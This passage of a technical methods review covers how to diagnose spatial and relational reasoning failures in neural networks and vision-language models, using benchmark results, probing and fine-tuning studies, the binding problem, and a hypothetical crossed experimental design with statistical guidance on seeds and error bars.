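- **Match the computation, and count the whole system.** A parameter count is a poor substitute, because a relation network with few parameters may run *g* thousands of times per image. On the same-different task, SLOT-DWN's reasoning part needs 0.2 million arithmetic operations and OCRA's needs 58 million. But the slot encoder needs about 10,800 million, so the two complete systems differ by only about 0.5%. Matching can also overturn expectations, as when Tong and Pehlevan's MLPs beat transformers at equal compute.
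- **Give both networks the same inputs, labels and number of tuning attempts.** Santoro and colleagues credit their module with raising CLEVR accuracy from 68.5% to 95.5%. Their own retuned attention system, trained end to end, scored 76.6%, so about 8 of those 27 points did not require the module.
- **Use several random starts.** FiLM's accuracy on CLEVR varied with a standard deviation of 0.4 points over five runs, so a lead of half a point in single runs means little. All-or-nothing tasks need more runs. If a network learns in half of its runs, three runs will all fail one time in eight, and ten runs about one time in 1,000.
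- **Plot a full learning curve for both.** Eren and colleagues tested four networks on finding the odd panel out of three. With 1,000 training examples, GAMR, one of the attention-based networks that Puebla and Bowers had tested, came last with 89%, while the others scored about 94%. With 100 examples it came first with 82%, and the two transformer-based networks fell to 44% and 34%, where guessing gives 33%. If two curves meet as the data increase, the architectures differ in how much data they need, not in what they can learn.
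- **Add an out-of-distribution test**, along with a non-relational task on the same new images. Choose the kind of novelty in advance, since a design that copes with new shapes may not cope with longer tasks.
- **Follow up with single changes.** Once one system has won, swap its parts into the other one by one. If the advantage moves with the encoder, the comparison was about features and not about the wiring that relates the objects.

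## Applying the tests to large vision-language models

Swapping a network's parts one at a time requires retraining it, which is rarely possible with a large vision-language model. Its maker pretrained it on images and text that outsiders cannot inspect, and almost nobody else can afford to repeat the training. Some makers publish the weights, so anyone can examine the model's features and train it further, while others give access only to the model's answers.

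| Earlier test | Published weights | Answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the image, or ask a companion question | Possible | Possible |
| Replace the image with a description | Possible | Possible |
| Probe or swap features | Possible | Not possible |
| Plot a learning curve | Only for data added after pretraining | Only if the maker offers further training |
| Vary how much the features change | Train some layers and freeze the rest | Not possible |
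| Change the architecture | Rebuild a smaller model with one part changed | Not possible |

Outsiders cannot fully replace two checks that require access to the pretraining data. They cannot measure the model's accuracy on that data, so they cannot tell whether it failed to fit relational examples or fitted them but failed to generalise. They also cannot be sure that a test is out of distribution, because they don't know what the data contained, although newly generated images are the closest substitute.

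### Where a relation can be lost

Most of these models have three parts. An image encoder cuts the picture into patches and produces a list of features for each. A small network, the connector, converts these lists into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the patches and the question together, layer by layer, and turns the features at the last position into a score for every possible next word.

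Suppose we ask a model whether a cup is to the left of a plate. The encoder may record both objects but record their positions too imprecisely. The connector may blur positions when it merges patches. The language model may receive both positions and never compare them, or it may compare them but not use the result when choosing between "yes" and "no".

The order of the patches can also cause trouble, because many systems feed them to the language model as one sequence. Suppose there are 16 rows of 16 patches, numbered row by row from zero. Patch 37 is in column 5 and patch 50 is in column 2, so patch 50 comes later in the sequence but lies further left. To compare horizontal positions, the model has to compute each number's remainder after division by 16, unless the features already contain the column.

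### How the strongest models scored in November 2026

By late 2026, the best commercial models could answer many spatial questions about photographs better than people. *FlowBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives models a picture, describes how one object would move, and asks about the scene after the move. In one type of question, models must identify the three objects that will be closest to the moved one. The real images come from videos of robots handling objects on tables, and the simulated ones show rooms in computer-generated homes.

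Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran several commercial models on four existing benchmarks in *Internalizing Multi-View Geometry for Spatial Intelligence*. The Claude column shows Claude Fable 5.1 in the first two rows and Claude Opus 5.5 in the rest.

| Accuracy (%) | GPT-6 Astra | Claude | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowBench, real images | 89.9 | 88.9 | 77.2 |
| FlowBench, simulated rooms | 60.2 | 56.6 | 64.2 |
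| MindCube-Tiny (building a scene from several views) | 84.2 | 83.9 | – |
| SPAR-Bench (relations between objects) | 70.2 | 72.0 | – |
| BLINK (spatial perception) | 83.0 | 84.8 | – |
| ViewSpatial (taking another viewpoint) | 57.0 | 56.0 | – |

Tencent's Hy4 had the highest average on the last four tests, 77.4%. All six general models that Fu and colleagues tested scored between 54.8% and 57.9% on ViewSpatial.

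The FlowBench averages combine question types with very different accuracies. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on left-right questions about simulated rooms. On questions about the three closest objects it scored 23%, compared with 5% for guessing and 25% for people. To test whether the difficulty was imagining the move, Liu and colleagues also showed the models the picture from after the move and asked the same question. This raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy by 3.1 points on real images. It lowered every commercial model's accuracy in the simulated rooms, so most of the difficulty there must lie in judging distances from the picture. The commercial models answered only 20% to 50% of the questions, and they may have seen the robot videos, which are public, in training.

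*Reconstruction as Spatial Evaluation* (2026) found the same weakness with distances. Every model tested recovered the relative layout of objects better than their measured positions, in every kind of scene. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, 59.5, but completed only 30.3% of navigation tasks.

Older scores don't measure what current models can do. *SPATIALAB* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, February 2026) tested models including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini, which newer ones have since replaced. The best model scored 54.9% on multiple-choice questions about everyday photographs, against 87.6% for people.

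Reasoning effort also has to stay fixed in any comparison. On simulated questions about how many objects will be near the moved one, GPT-6 Astra scored 19% at its lowest effort and 40% at its highest. *StateSight* (Lin, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 correctly counted the connected regions in a 10-by-10 grid in 28.3% of cases, compared with 64.3% for people. Lin turned reasoning off and set image detail to low, so this result is weak evidence of what the model can do at full effort.

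### Replacing the picture with words

Describing a puzzle in words tests whether a model can do the reasoning without reading the picture. In *VisRes Bench*, Törtei, Dahou and colleagues (2025) made matrix puzzles from photographs and gave GPT-5 some of them in words, with cells such as "3 blue globes". Each puzzle has four candidate answers, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy.

| GPT-5 accuracy (%) | From pictures | From words |
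|---|---|---|
| Rules about one attribute | 49.8 | 85.0 |
| Rules about several attributes | 34.4 | 66.0 |

GPT-5 could evidently work out many of these rules, and Törtei and colleagues conclude that its main problem is turning the picture into symbols. To check this, they asked it about single cells. GPT-5 named the colour correctly 97.6% of the time and the number of objects 94.2%, but the orientation only 49.6%.

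Small error rates in reading images add up over a puzzle. In the simplest counting puzzle, all three cells of a row contain the same number of objects, so the solver must read two cells and four candidate answers. If GPT-5 reads each one correctly with probability 0.942 and errors are independent, it reads all six correctly with probability 0.942<sup>6</sup>, or about 70%. It solved 61% of these puzzles, so misreading could explain most of its failures.

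Perception errors do not explain all the other failures. In one colour puzzle, two cells in each row share a colour and the third differs. GPT-5 has about a 75% chance of reading all eight visible cells and the four candidates correctly, yet it scored 51%. It may have had trouble finding the rule across several pictures even when it could name every colour.

The written version fixes several possible faults at once, as the tables of object properties did in the CLEVR experiments. A useful intermediate test would have the model describe each cell in its own words, with only those descriptions then given to a fresh copy of the model. If the copy solved the puzzles, the original model could read the cells well enough but had failed to use what it read. If the copy failed too, the descriptions would show which details were wrong.

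Enlarging the images from 512 to 2,048 pixels across also raised GPT-5's accuracy, from 42.8% to 49.0% on single-attribute rules and from 31.6% to 40.1% on the others. Both scores are still far below those achieved when the input was words instead of images, so low resolution is only part of the problem.

Text also has an advantage on other tasks. *The Illusion of Replacement*, a review by Rezaee (2026), cites synthetic spatial tasks on which text-only models beat vision-language models that were shown the same information in an image.

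### Sophon: information present, answers at chance

In *Sophon*, Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher (2026) traced a failure through the internals of several models. Each image shows the same pattern of points in red and in blue, with one set shifted, rescaled or rotated. A typical question is which way the red points must move to line up with the blue ones. The points lie along a line, on an ordinary grid or on a circular one. The images contain no familiar objects, so a model cannot rely on where cups and tables usually are.

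Four open models with 7 to 8 billion weights averaged 47% to 52%, close to chance. One of them, Qwen2.5-VL, had scored 88.8% on BLINK's spatial questions, yet it answered "counterclockwise" to all 200 rotation questions. Three older commercial models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) scored 77% to 83%. People scored 84% to 94% on seven of the eight question groups.

Gazak and colleagues then looked for where the open models lose the answer. Linear probes on the image encoders identified the direction of the change with 83% to 85% accuracy. Probes on the language model, at the position where it produces its answer, distinguished left from right with 80% to 86% accuracy in every architecture, even in the final layer. When LLaVA-NeXT received the points' coordinates as text, its accuracy at judging whether the two sets were aligned rose from 47% to 89% in the one-dimensional version.

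They also found that when a model answered wrongly, it typically ranked the right word second. But if the question allows only "left" and "right", a model that wrongly outputs one will usually rank the other second. The result shows that the model can identify which words are possible answers, but not that it can identify the relation.

#### Fine-tuning one component at a time

To find where a repair was possible, they fine-tuned different parts of each model on 1,000 Sophon examples. They used LoRA, which freezes a layer's weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is scaled and added to W. At the rank of 32 used here, LoRA trains 2 × 4,096 × 32 = 262,144 numbers for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, or 1.6% of the matrix's roughly 16.8 million weights.

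The researchers split the language model into a "workspace" of early and middle layers and a "reader" made up of the last few. In LLaVA-OneVision, for example, the workspace is the first 23 of 28 layers.

| Part trained | Effect |
|---|---|
| Image encoder only | Accuracy stayed near its starting level in three of the four models |
| Reader only | Between −3% and 17% of the gain from training the whole language model |
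| Workspace only | 96% to 102% of that gain in three models, and more than the full gain in Qwen2.5-VL |

With only the workspace trained, Idefics3 reached 86.1%, LLaVA-NeXT 84.2%, LLaVA-OneVision 82.5% and Qwen2.5-VL 70.8%. Three of the four matched or beat the commercial models, although they were trained on images from the same generator as the test images.

Undoing parts of the training afterwards led to the same conclusion. In models with every part trained, undoing the changes to the image encoder shifted accuracy by at most 1.3 points, while undoing those to the workspace returned every model's accuracy to between 52% and 55%.

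#### A routing fault or too little task data?

Gazak and colleagues conclude that the models have the ability to reason about space but suffer from a routing bottleneck, meaning that the spatial information is present but never reaches the answer in a usable form. The fine-tuning results support them on where the fault lies, since the encoder's features hardly changed and changing the workspace was enough.

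But finding where a fault lies doesn't show what caused it. The 1,000 examples paired pictures with their answers, so they supplied the task data that might have been missing. A probe also learns from labelled examples, so its success doesn't show that the model had already worked out the direction. The routing may be poor because pretraining contained too few examples that required it. Gazak and colleagues suspect the brief training that joins the encoder to the language model, which is partly a data explanation.

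Other results suggest that fine-tuning did not simply remove a general blockage. Training on the ordinary grid did not help Qwen2.5-VL on the circular grid, where its accuracy on questions about direction fell from 51% to 26% because it answered with directions from the ordinary grid. Training on the circular grid raised every model's accuracy on the ordinary grid, by 22 to 50 points. New colours lowered the fine-tuned models' accuracy by 11 to 30 points, and swapping the roles of red and blue lowered it by 17 to 26 points in three of them. Changing the markers or background made little difference. The models had therefore learned to read the geometry, but their answers depended partly on the colours used in training.

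The routing account does not fit rotation well. Probes on the encoders identified shifts and changes of scale with 97% to 100% accuracy, but rotations with only 57% to 78%. After 1,000 examples about rotation alone, Qwen2.5-VL still scored 51% on rotation. The encoder's features may be too poor for this relation, or 1,000 examples may be too few. A larger version with 32 billion weights scored 91.5% on shifts along a line but 48.2% on direction of rotation, so no single average or diagnosis describes these models.

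One experiment could test whether a model lacks knowledge of the task or can't connect pictures to answers. The investigator would fine-tune the language model on Sophon questions with the coordinates written out, then test it on pictures. Success would mean that it had lacked training on the task but could already use the visual features. If it learned the text version and still failed on the pictures, it would need examples that connect visual features to answers. Learning curves for both kinds of training would show how many examples of each it needed.

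### When the information is missing

The failure can also start earlier. Fu and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-4B several photographs of the same scene and trained a probe to recover the three-dimensional position of each visible patch relative to the first camera. It recovered 60.6% of the positions for patches in the first photograph but only 11.2% for those in the others. The model represented the individual views but hardly combined them into one scene.

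Ordinary fine-tuning on spatial questions raised the model's average on the four benchmarks from 50.6% to 62.7%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 65.1%. But these averages don't reveal two remaining weaknesses. The probe still recovered only 14.2% and 16.0% of the points in the other photographs. On questions about how the camera had moved between two views, the two fine-tuned models scored 53.3% and 56.6%, and every error put the second camera on the mirrored side.

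Fu and colleagues then added a few extra positions to the model's input sequence and trained the features there to hold the points' coordinates and the cameras' positions. They also trained the model to recompute these features whenever its reasoning moved to a new viewpoint. After this training, the probe recovered 65.1% of the points in the other photographs, and accuracy on the camera questions rose to 96.4%. Adding the positions without the geometric training changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points, so the extra positions alone do not explain the gain.

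They also checked that the model used the new features. Replacing the features for the latest viewpoint with those for the first changed 9.1% of the answers, while random changes of the same size changed 1.6%. The effect was larger (28%) on a set of questions whose views barely overlap.

After reinforcement learning, a version with 9 billion weights averaged 74.0% on the four benchmarks, about level with GPT-6 Astra (73.6%). Some of its training data came from two of those benchmarks, MindCube and SPAR, so the other two allow a fairer comparison. It scored 77.8% on BLINK, against 83.0% for GPT-6 Astra, and 58.1% on ViewSpatial, against 57.0%.

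This repair required almost no change to the architecture, so an inherent architectural limit is an unlikely cause. The training supplied intermediate answers that the final labels contain only indirectly, as the hints about shapes did in the pentomino experiments. Sophon and this study together show that the same family of models can hold the information for one relation and lack it for another, so an investigator needs to probe for the relation in question.

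### Changing the encoder and the position code

Outsiders can test the architecture by rebuilding a smaller system. LLaVA, whose design and training data are public, joins an image encoder to a language model. *Spatial Reasoning Is Not a Free Lunch* (Alam, Murali and colleagues, 2026) compares LLaVA models with 7 billion weights that differ in two respects.

The first is the encoder. SigLIP, like CLIP, learns to match whole images with captions, while AIMv2 learns to generate an image patch by patch and then its caption. The second is the position code. LLaVA normally gives each patch a single position in a sequence, whereas the two-dimensional version gives it a row and a column.

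The table below shows some of the scores, with an independently trained model of similar size in the last row. VSR tests whether a model can tell if a sentence about a spatial relation is true of a photograph. CV-Bench contains two-dimensional spatial questions, TopViewRS uses maps seen from above, and CountBenchQA tests counting.

| Accuracy (%) | VSR | CV-Bench | TopViewRS | CountBenchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
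| CLIP (original LLaVA) | 55.8 | 49.0 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| CLIP, two-dimensional code | 57.2 | 44.3 | 28.3 | 29.0 |
| AIMv2 | 56.2 | 46.6 | 33.9 | 73.9 |
| AIMv2, two-dimensional code | 60.3 | 43.2 | 33.8 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 89.1 | 75.4 | 45.6 | 89.1 |

Alam and colleagues conclude that the choice of encoder matters most for spatial performance. It clearly matters for counting, where AIMv2 scored 27 points higher than CLIP. But the original CLIP model beat all the variants on three of the seven benchmarks, including CV-Bench and TopViewRS, so AIMv2 is not a better encoder for spatial tasks in general. The encoders were also trained on different data, so even a clear advantage would not show that the training objective caused it.

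The two-dimensional code raised the VSR score by 1.4 to 4.1 points with all four encoders, but it raised only 11 of the 28 scores across all seven benchmarks. Knowing the row and column may help with sentences about position, but the lack of this information is not the main reason for LLaVA's low scores. Qwen2.5-VL leads the best LLaVA variant on VSR by nearly 29 points, but it differs in data, training and design, so we cannot attribute the lead to any one of them.

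### The case for a shortage of spatial data

Captions are a plausible cause of these failures. Someone who captions a photograph of a cup and a plate has little reason to say which is on the left, because anyone can see it. When captions do mention a relation, it is often the usual one for those objects, such as a cup on a table. A model can then guess the relation from the objects.

CLIP's training adds to the problem, because the encoder only has to tell an image's caption from those of other images. If the caption is "a dog to the left of a car" and the others describe beaches and birthday cakes, the words "dog" and "car" are enough to identify it. The encoder needs the relation only if a competing caption says "a car to the left of a dog", and randomly chosen captions will rarely include one like that.

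Outsiders cannot count how often a commercial model's training captions state a relation, but they can add spatial data to an open model and see what improves. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on 420,000 automatically generated questions about simulated rooms. Its accuracy rose by 29.5 points to 76.3% on simulated test scenes, and by 16.9 points to 59.6% on real images.

Training raised the model's accuracy by about as much (17.9 points) on the companion questions, which showed it the picture after the move so that it no longer had to imagine it. The gain on real images therefore came from better reading of spatial relations, not from a better ability to imagine changes. The improvement was also uneven, with accuracy rising from 7.9% to 58.0% on questions about the three closest objects but falling from 38.2% to 29.5% on counting nearby objects.

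Broader training data seem to produce smaller but more general gains. *Trace* (Alam, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on 64,000 generated problems drawn from 1,000 kinds of visual task. The average score on 24 outside benchmarks rose by 3.5 points for a model with 3 billion weights and by 4.1 points for one with 7 billion. The larger model improved on all 24. These benchmarks cover visual reasoning in general, so the averages do not show how much reasoning about relations between objects improved.

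Training on more task data does not always close the gap with human accuracy. Törtei and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion weights to complete missing or degraded parts of photographs, using 100,000 images for each type of task. Its accuracy rose from 24.5% to 43.7%, while people averaged 90.4%. They used only one training-set size, so the result does not show whether more images would have helped. The task mostly requires matching patches of an image, so it tests perception more than relational reasoning.

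### The binding problem

The strongest architectural explanation concerns binding, the problem of keeping track of which features belong to which object. If a system adds up the features of everything in an image, a red square and a blue circle give the same total as a blue square and a red circle, namely one each of red, blue, square and circle. No later layer can then tell the two images apart.

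A network could give every combination of attributes its own feature, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures make 1,000. It could also label features by object or process one object at a time. Vision-language models keep separate features for each image patch, which avoids the simplest form of the problem, but they still have to link the patches of one object and keep them separate from the rest while they answer.

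If binding failure is the cause, errors should increase when several objects share features, and many should be swaps, such as calling the square blue when only the circle is. Accuracy should recover when the model sees one object at a time. A general shortage of spatial data does not predict this pattern.

The VisRes puzzles offer a rough check for a binding problem. When the rules involved several attributes instead of one, GPT-5's score fell 15 points with puzzles shown as pictures and 19 points with puzzles described in words, where binding is easy. Much of the added difficulty must therefore come from the rules. But as a share of its margin over guessing, GPT-5 lost more with pictures (about 60%) than with words (about 30%), so a binding problem is possible, though these results don't demonstrate one.

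FlowBench shows a related failure in a model that generates a picture of the scene after the move and then answers from that picture. The model's accuracy fell by 18 points on questions that require comparing the moved object with six others, while left-right questions were unaffected. Liu and colleagues found that the generated pictures often lost the identity or exact position of marked objects. In one case, the dot marking a garbage can had disappeared. The model lost this object information when it drew the picture, so the result does not show that the original image features had the same fault.

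The fine-tuning results suggest that binding is not an inherent limit for small numbers of objects. To choose the three closest objects, a model must keep track of several marked objects without mixing them up, and Qwen3-VL-8B improved at this by 50 points on real images without any change to its architecture. Binding may still make such tasks harder to learn, or cause failures in more crowded scenes. To test this, an investigator could hold the number of objects fixed and increase how many features they share, then hold the shared features fixed and add objects. Running both tests before and after fine-tuning would show whether training eliminates the swaps or they still occur in larger scenes.

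## Combining the tests in one experiment

Testing one repair at a time can miss causes that act together. On relational matching, for example, Lepori and colleagues' two extra training signals did little separately but raised accuracy to 94% when combined.

An interaction measures how far the effect of one change depends on another. If M is accuracy and each subscript shows whether a change is present (1) or absent (0), the interaction is

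M<sub>11</sub> − M<sub>10</sub> − M<sub>01</sub> + M<sub>00</sub>,

the formula that *CONCORD-Rec* (2026) applies to a recommendation system. For the two signals it is 94.1 − 54.4 − 50.1 + 50.1 = 39.7 points. A value of zero means that the two gains simply add up. Near 100% the formula misleads, because two changes that each raise accuracy from 50% to 95% have no room to add up.

Architecture and training images can interact too. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, the CLIP transformer beat the CLIP ResNet-50 by 97.8% to 83.9% on unfamiliar kinds of image after both had trained on squiggles, but lost by 82.0% to 88.9% after both had trained on handwritten characters. The interaction, which is the change in the transformer's lead, is 13.9 + 6.9 = 20.8 points. But these averages come from median scores over five random starts, and two of the five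 ResNets trained on characters did much worse than the others. The ranking also changed when the test included four more sets of greyed or masked objects. The transformer then led after training on characters as well, by 92.9% to 86.9%. An experiment that crosses architecture with training images therefore still needs enough random starts and a good test.

### A crossed design for Sort-of-CLEVR

A CNN with an MLP scored 63% on Sort-of-CLEVR's relational questions. The study of this model described here is hypothetical, and its outcomes are invented for illustration.

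The study needs a better measure than the 63%, which mixes counting with the nearest and farthest questions. Even those distance questions have a shortcut. The nearest object is equally likely to be any of the other five, so a network can ignore distance and answer with the commonest shape among them. All five match in 1/16 of images, four match in 5/16 and three in 10/16, so this strategy is right

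(1/16 × 100) + (5/16 × 80) + (10/16 × 60) ≈ 69%

of the time. A rise from 52% to 69% would therefore be no evidence that the network compares distances. The test should use only images in which the five shapes are mixed, and the right answer should be the rarer shape in half of the questions. The shortcut then scores 50%.

The design crosses five factors:

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Architecture | The same CNN followed by an MLP or by a relation network |
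| Amount | 9,800, 39,200 or 156,800 training images |
| Variety | A new layout for every image, or one layout for every four images |
| Feature learning | γ as in the original network, or ten times as large |
| Training order | Random, or mostly from easy questions to hard ones |

These make 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations, and five random seeds for each make 240 runs.

A layout is the set of positions of the six objects. Images that share a layout differ in which object has which colour and shape. A set of 39,200 images with four per layout has 9,800 layouts, as many as the original training set, so comparing the two sets measures the effect of adding images without adding layouts. To measure the effect of adding layouts, the same set can be compared with 39,200 images that each have their own layout.

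The easy questions are the non-relational ones and those in which one object is clearly the nearest. Both orders use every question equally often. Every run also has the same number of training steps, so larger datasets don't get longer training. Funke and colleagues did this with the SVRT problems, using 10 passes through 28,000 images, 280 through 1,000 and 2,800 through 100, so that each run processed 280,000 images.

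Each seed should change the starting weights and draw a new set of training images. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that the data sample, the starting weights and the choice of training settings all markedly affect comparisons. Changing only the seed leaves the training settings fixed, and *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) points out that this samples a small, biased part of what an architecture can do. Trying four learning rates once in each combination would add 192 runs, raising the total from 240 to about 430.

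### Running the cheap checks first

Most of that cost is avoidable if the investigator works in stages:

1. **Use the existing network.** Read its training accuracy, split its scores by question type, and train a probe to report the objects' coordinates. None of this requires retraining the network.
2. **Skip the images.** Train the MLP on tables of the objects' true properties, as in the earlier test for poor features. These runs are quick because they need no CNN.
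3. **Make single changes.** Run the original set-up and five variants with five seeds each, which makes 30 runs. The variants are 39,200 images with the old number of layouts, 39,200 images with a layout each, the larger γ, the easy-to-hard order and the relation network.
4. **Run half of the combinations.** With only the two smaller amounts, there are 32 combinations, and a well-chosen 16 are usually enough.

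Each factor has one setting labelled +1 and the other labelled −1, and the 16 combinations are those whose five labels multiply to +1. If +1 stands for the relation network, the larger amount, a layout per image, the larger γ and the easy-to-hard order, stage 3 has already covered two of the 16. The other 14 need 70 runs, which brings the total for stages 3 and 4 to 100.

This half lets the investigator estimate the effect of each factor and the interaction of each pair separately. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) uses a smaller version, with 8 of the 16 combinations of four components. Running only half the combinations relies on interactions among three or more factors being small. A network that learns only when three changes are made together would break that assumption, so if only one combination succeeds, the investigator should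 test every combination of the factors involved.

### What each explanation predicts

The predictions below are for the CNN with an MLP, starting from the original set-up. "Flat" means no clear change in accuracy on new images.

| Change | Too few images | Too few layouts | Too little feature learning | Training gets stuck | Inherent limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, but check training accuracy | High | High | High | Near chance | High or near chance |
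| Four times the images, same number of layouts | Rises | Flat | Flat or rises slightly | Flat | Flat |
| Four times the images, a new layout for each | Rises about as much | Rises | Rises slightly | Flat | Flat |
| Ten times the γ | Flat | Flat | Rises | Could go either way | Flat |
| Easy-to-hard order | Flat | Flat | Flat | Rises for at least some seeds | Flat |
| Relation network instead of MLP | May rise | May rise | May rise | May rise | Rises |

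The comparison in the last row is the least useful for telling the explanations apart, although researchers publish it most often. A relation network may need less data or be easier to train, so its success is compatible with every explanation in the table.

The column for an inherent limit is mostly flat, but any column will be flat if the changes are too small. Quadrupling the images may not be enough if the network needs ten times as many, so the full design includes a third amount of images.

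Some predictions are about how two changes interact. If Tong and Pehlevan are right that rich training makes a staged curriculum unnecessary, the easy-to-hard order should help at the original γ but make little difference at the larger γ.

### How far chance can move a score

The standard error of a measured accuracy is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the true accuracy and *n* is the number of independent questions. When *p* is 50%, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points for 200 questions and 1.1 for 2,000. A network that guesses with 50% accuracy will therefore score between about 43% and 57% in 95% of tests with 200 questions, and between about 48% and 52% in 95% of tests with 2,000.

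The 2,000 relational questions about Sort-of-CLEVR's 200 held-out images aren't independent. An image allows only 18 different relational questions, all of which depend on the same six objects, so if the network misplaces one object, several answers can go wrong together. If *r* is the correlation between answers about the same image, ten questions per image multiply the standard error by √(1 + 9*r*). This raises it from 1.1 points to 1.5 if *r* = 0.1, and to 3.5 if *r* = 1, the same as with only 200 independent questions.

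*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured this effect in tests of language models. Accounting for questions that share a passage roughly tripled the standard error on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but raised it by only 10% on another reading test.

The reported 52.3% on distance questions may be no better than guessing, because the standard error is at least 1.4 points if two thirds of the 2,000 questions concern distance. A program generates the images, so it is easy to make 10,000 new test images with one question each, which would reduce the standard error to 0.5 points. Both architectures should answer the same questions, because Miller shows that comparing their answers question by question reduces the standard error further if they tend to get the same questions wrong.

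A larger test set does not reduce differences between training runs. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same kind of ResNet 60,000 times on small photographs at each of several training lengths. After 64 passes through the data, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 points across runs. Almost all of this variation was noise from the finite test set, since runs that did well on one half of the test images did barely better than average on the other half. After four passes, the standard deviation was 0.56 points, and much of that reflected real differences between the networks. Jordan also found real differences when training was unstable or the test images differed in kind from the training images.

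Relational tasks often involve unstable training or new kinds of image, so ordinary image classification is a poor guide to how many seeds they need. In the PSVRT experiments, Ricci and colleagues had to separate the runs that learned (accuracy above 55%) from those that did not. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) and *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) both describe tasks that language models of the same size either solve or fail depending on the seed. Differences between runs can matter even without such a split between success and failure. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between runs was roughly twice the sampling error expected from 1,000 test items.

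Five seeds are few for an all-or-nothing task, and extra seeds are most useful where the runs disagree. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) found that, for networks that estimate their own uncertainty, the error from relying on one seed was concentrated at particular training-set sizes.

### Three invented outcomes

Suppose first that the CNN with an MLP fits its training images almost perfectly in every run and has the following average accuracy on new distance questions.

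| Accuracy (%), original γ, random order | 9,800 layouts | 39,200 layouts | 156,800 layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,800 images | 52 | – | – |
| 39,200 images | 54 | 77 | – |
| 156,800 images | – | 79 | 94 |

Quadrupling the layouts without adding images raises accuracy by 23 and then 15 points, while quadrupling the images without adding layouts raises it by 2 points both times. If the larger γ and the new order make no clear difference, the diagnosis is too little variety in the training layouts. If the relation network also reaches 93% with the original 9,800 layouts, it needs fewer layouts than the MLP, but the MLP can still learn the task.

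In the second outcome, two causes act together. All four averages are for 39,200 images.

| Accuracy (%) | 9,800 layouts | 39,200 layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Original γ | 54 | 58 |
| Ten times the γ | 57 | 91 |

More layouts alone add 4 points and the larger γ alone adds 3, so both together would give 61% if the gains simply added. The interaction is 91 − 57 − 58 + 54 = 30 points. If the seeds in each cell have a standard deviation of 4 points, the standard error is 4/√5 ≈ 1.8 points for each average, 2.5 for a difference between two cells, and 3.6 for the interaction. The interaction is therefore too large to be chance, though the single gains could easily be. The network needs both more layouts and features that change more. It makes little sense to divide the failure between the two causes here, because removing either repair loses most of the improvement.

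The third outcome leaves the cause open. With 39,200 images, a different layout for each image and the original γ, the five runs in random order score 50%, 51%, 52%, 49% and 51%. The five in easy-to-hard order score 51%, 50%, 52%, 94% and 51%. The nine failed runs are also near chance on their training images. The averages are 50.6% for random order and 59.6% for easy-to-hard order, but almost all of the gap comes from the one successful run. If the order made no difference and just one of the ten runs succeeded by chance, that run would be in the easy-to-hard group half of the time.

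Twenty more seeds for each order could show whether the order matters. If five of 25 runs then succeeded in the easy-to-hard order and none of 25 in random order, chance alone would put all five successes in the easy-to-hard group only about 2.5% of the time. The one successful run rules out an inherent limit for this task, because it scored 94% on new images in a test without the known shortcut.

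### When to write "limit"

*Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* gives a checklist that also works for comparing two networks. Researchers should isolate the mechanism they are testing, match the test conditions, distinguish a sufficient mechanism from a necessary one, state the conditions under which a conclusion applies, and avoid relying on human assumptions about how a task must be solved.

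The relation network's success shows that comparing pairs is sufficient under the conditions of the experiment, but not that it is necessary, since other designs may also work. Funke and colleagues made the same objection to Kim and colleagues' suggestion that same-different tasks call for feedback mechanisms such as attention, because the ResNet-50 that Funke and colleagues tested had succeeded without any.

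Their own result came from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. When the network started from random weights, its accuracy dropped only slightly on all but one of the spatial problems, but more on the same-different problems. The ResNet-50 also had many more layers than Kim and colleagues' CNNs, so the experiment doesn't show why those CNNs failed.

Another experiment by Funke and colleagues shows why aligned conditions matter. An earlier study had measured how sharply recognition drops when a small crop of a photograph gets slightly smaller. On crops selected for people, the drop was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for machines. When Funke and colleagues selected the crops for the machine instead, its drop was 0.99, so the apparent difference had come largely from the choice of crops. In the Sort-of-CLEVR study, a learning rate chosen for the relation network could put the MLP at a similar disadvantage.

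Human assumptions can also mislead us when a network succeeds. Funke and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to tell closed outlines from open ones, and it scored 99.95%. People would solve this by following the whole line. The network's score fell almost to chance when the lines changed colour or width, and a second network that could use only windows of 33 by 33 pixels still scored close to 90%. Similarly, a high score on distance questions doesn't prove that a network measures distances.

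For the Sort-of-CLEVR study, the wording should follow the result:

| Result for the CNN with an MLP | Wording it justifies |
|---|---|
| At least one run does well on new images without a shortcut | "Can learn the task", with the conditions stated |
| It fits the training images, but no run does well on new ones | "Did not generalise under these conditions" |
| No run rises above chance even on the training images | "Not learned under these conditions" |
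| A proof covers every setting of the weights, or every training method and any amount of data | "Inherent limit" |

One way to supply the proof in the last row would be to find two images that have different right answers but for which the CNN must give the MLP identical features, whatever the CNN's weights. Without a proof, if all 120 runs of the CNN with an MLP failed, the investigator could report only that it did not learn to compare distances when trained on up to 156,800 images, with the two values of γ, the two training orders and the learning rates tried.
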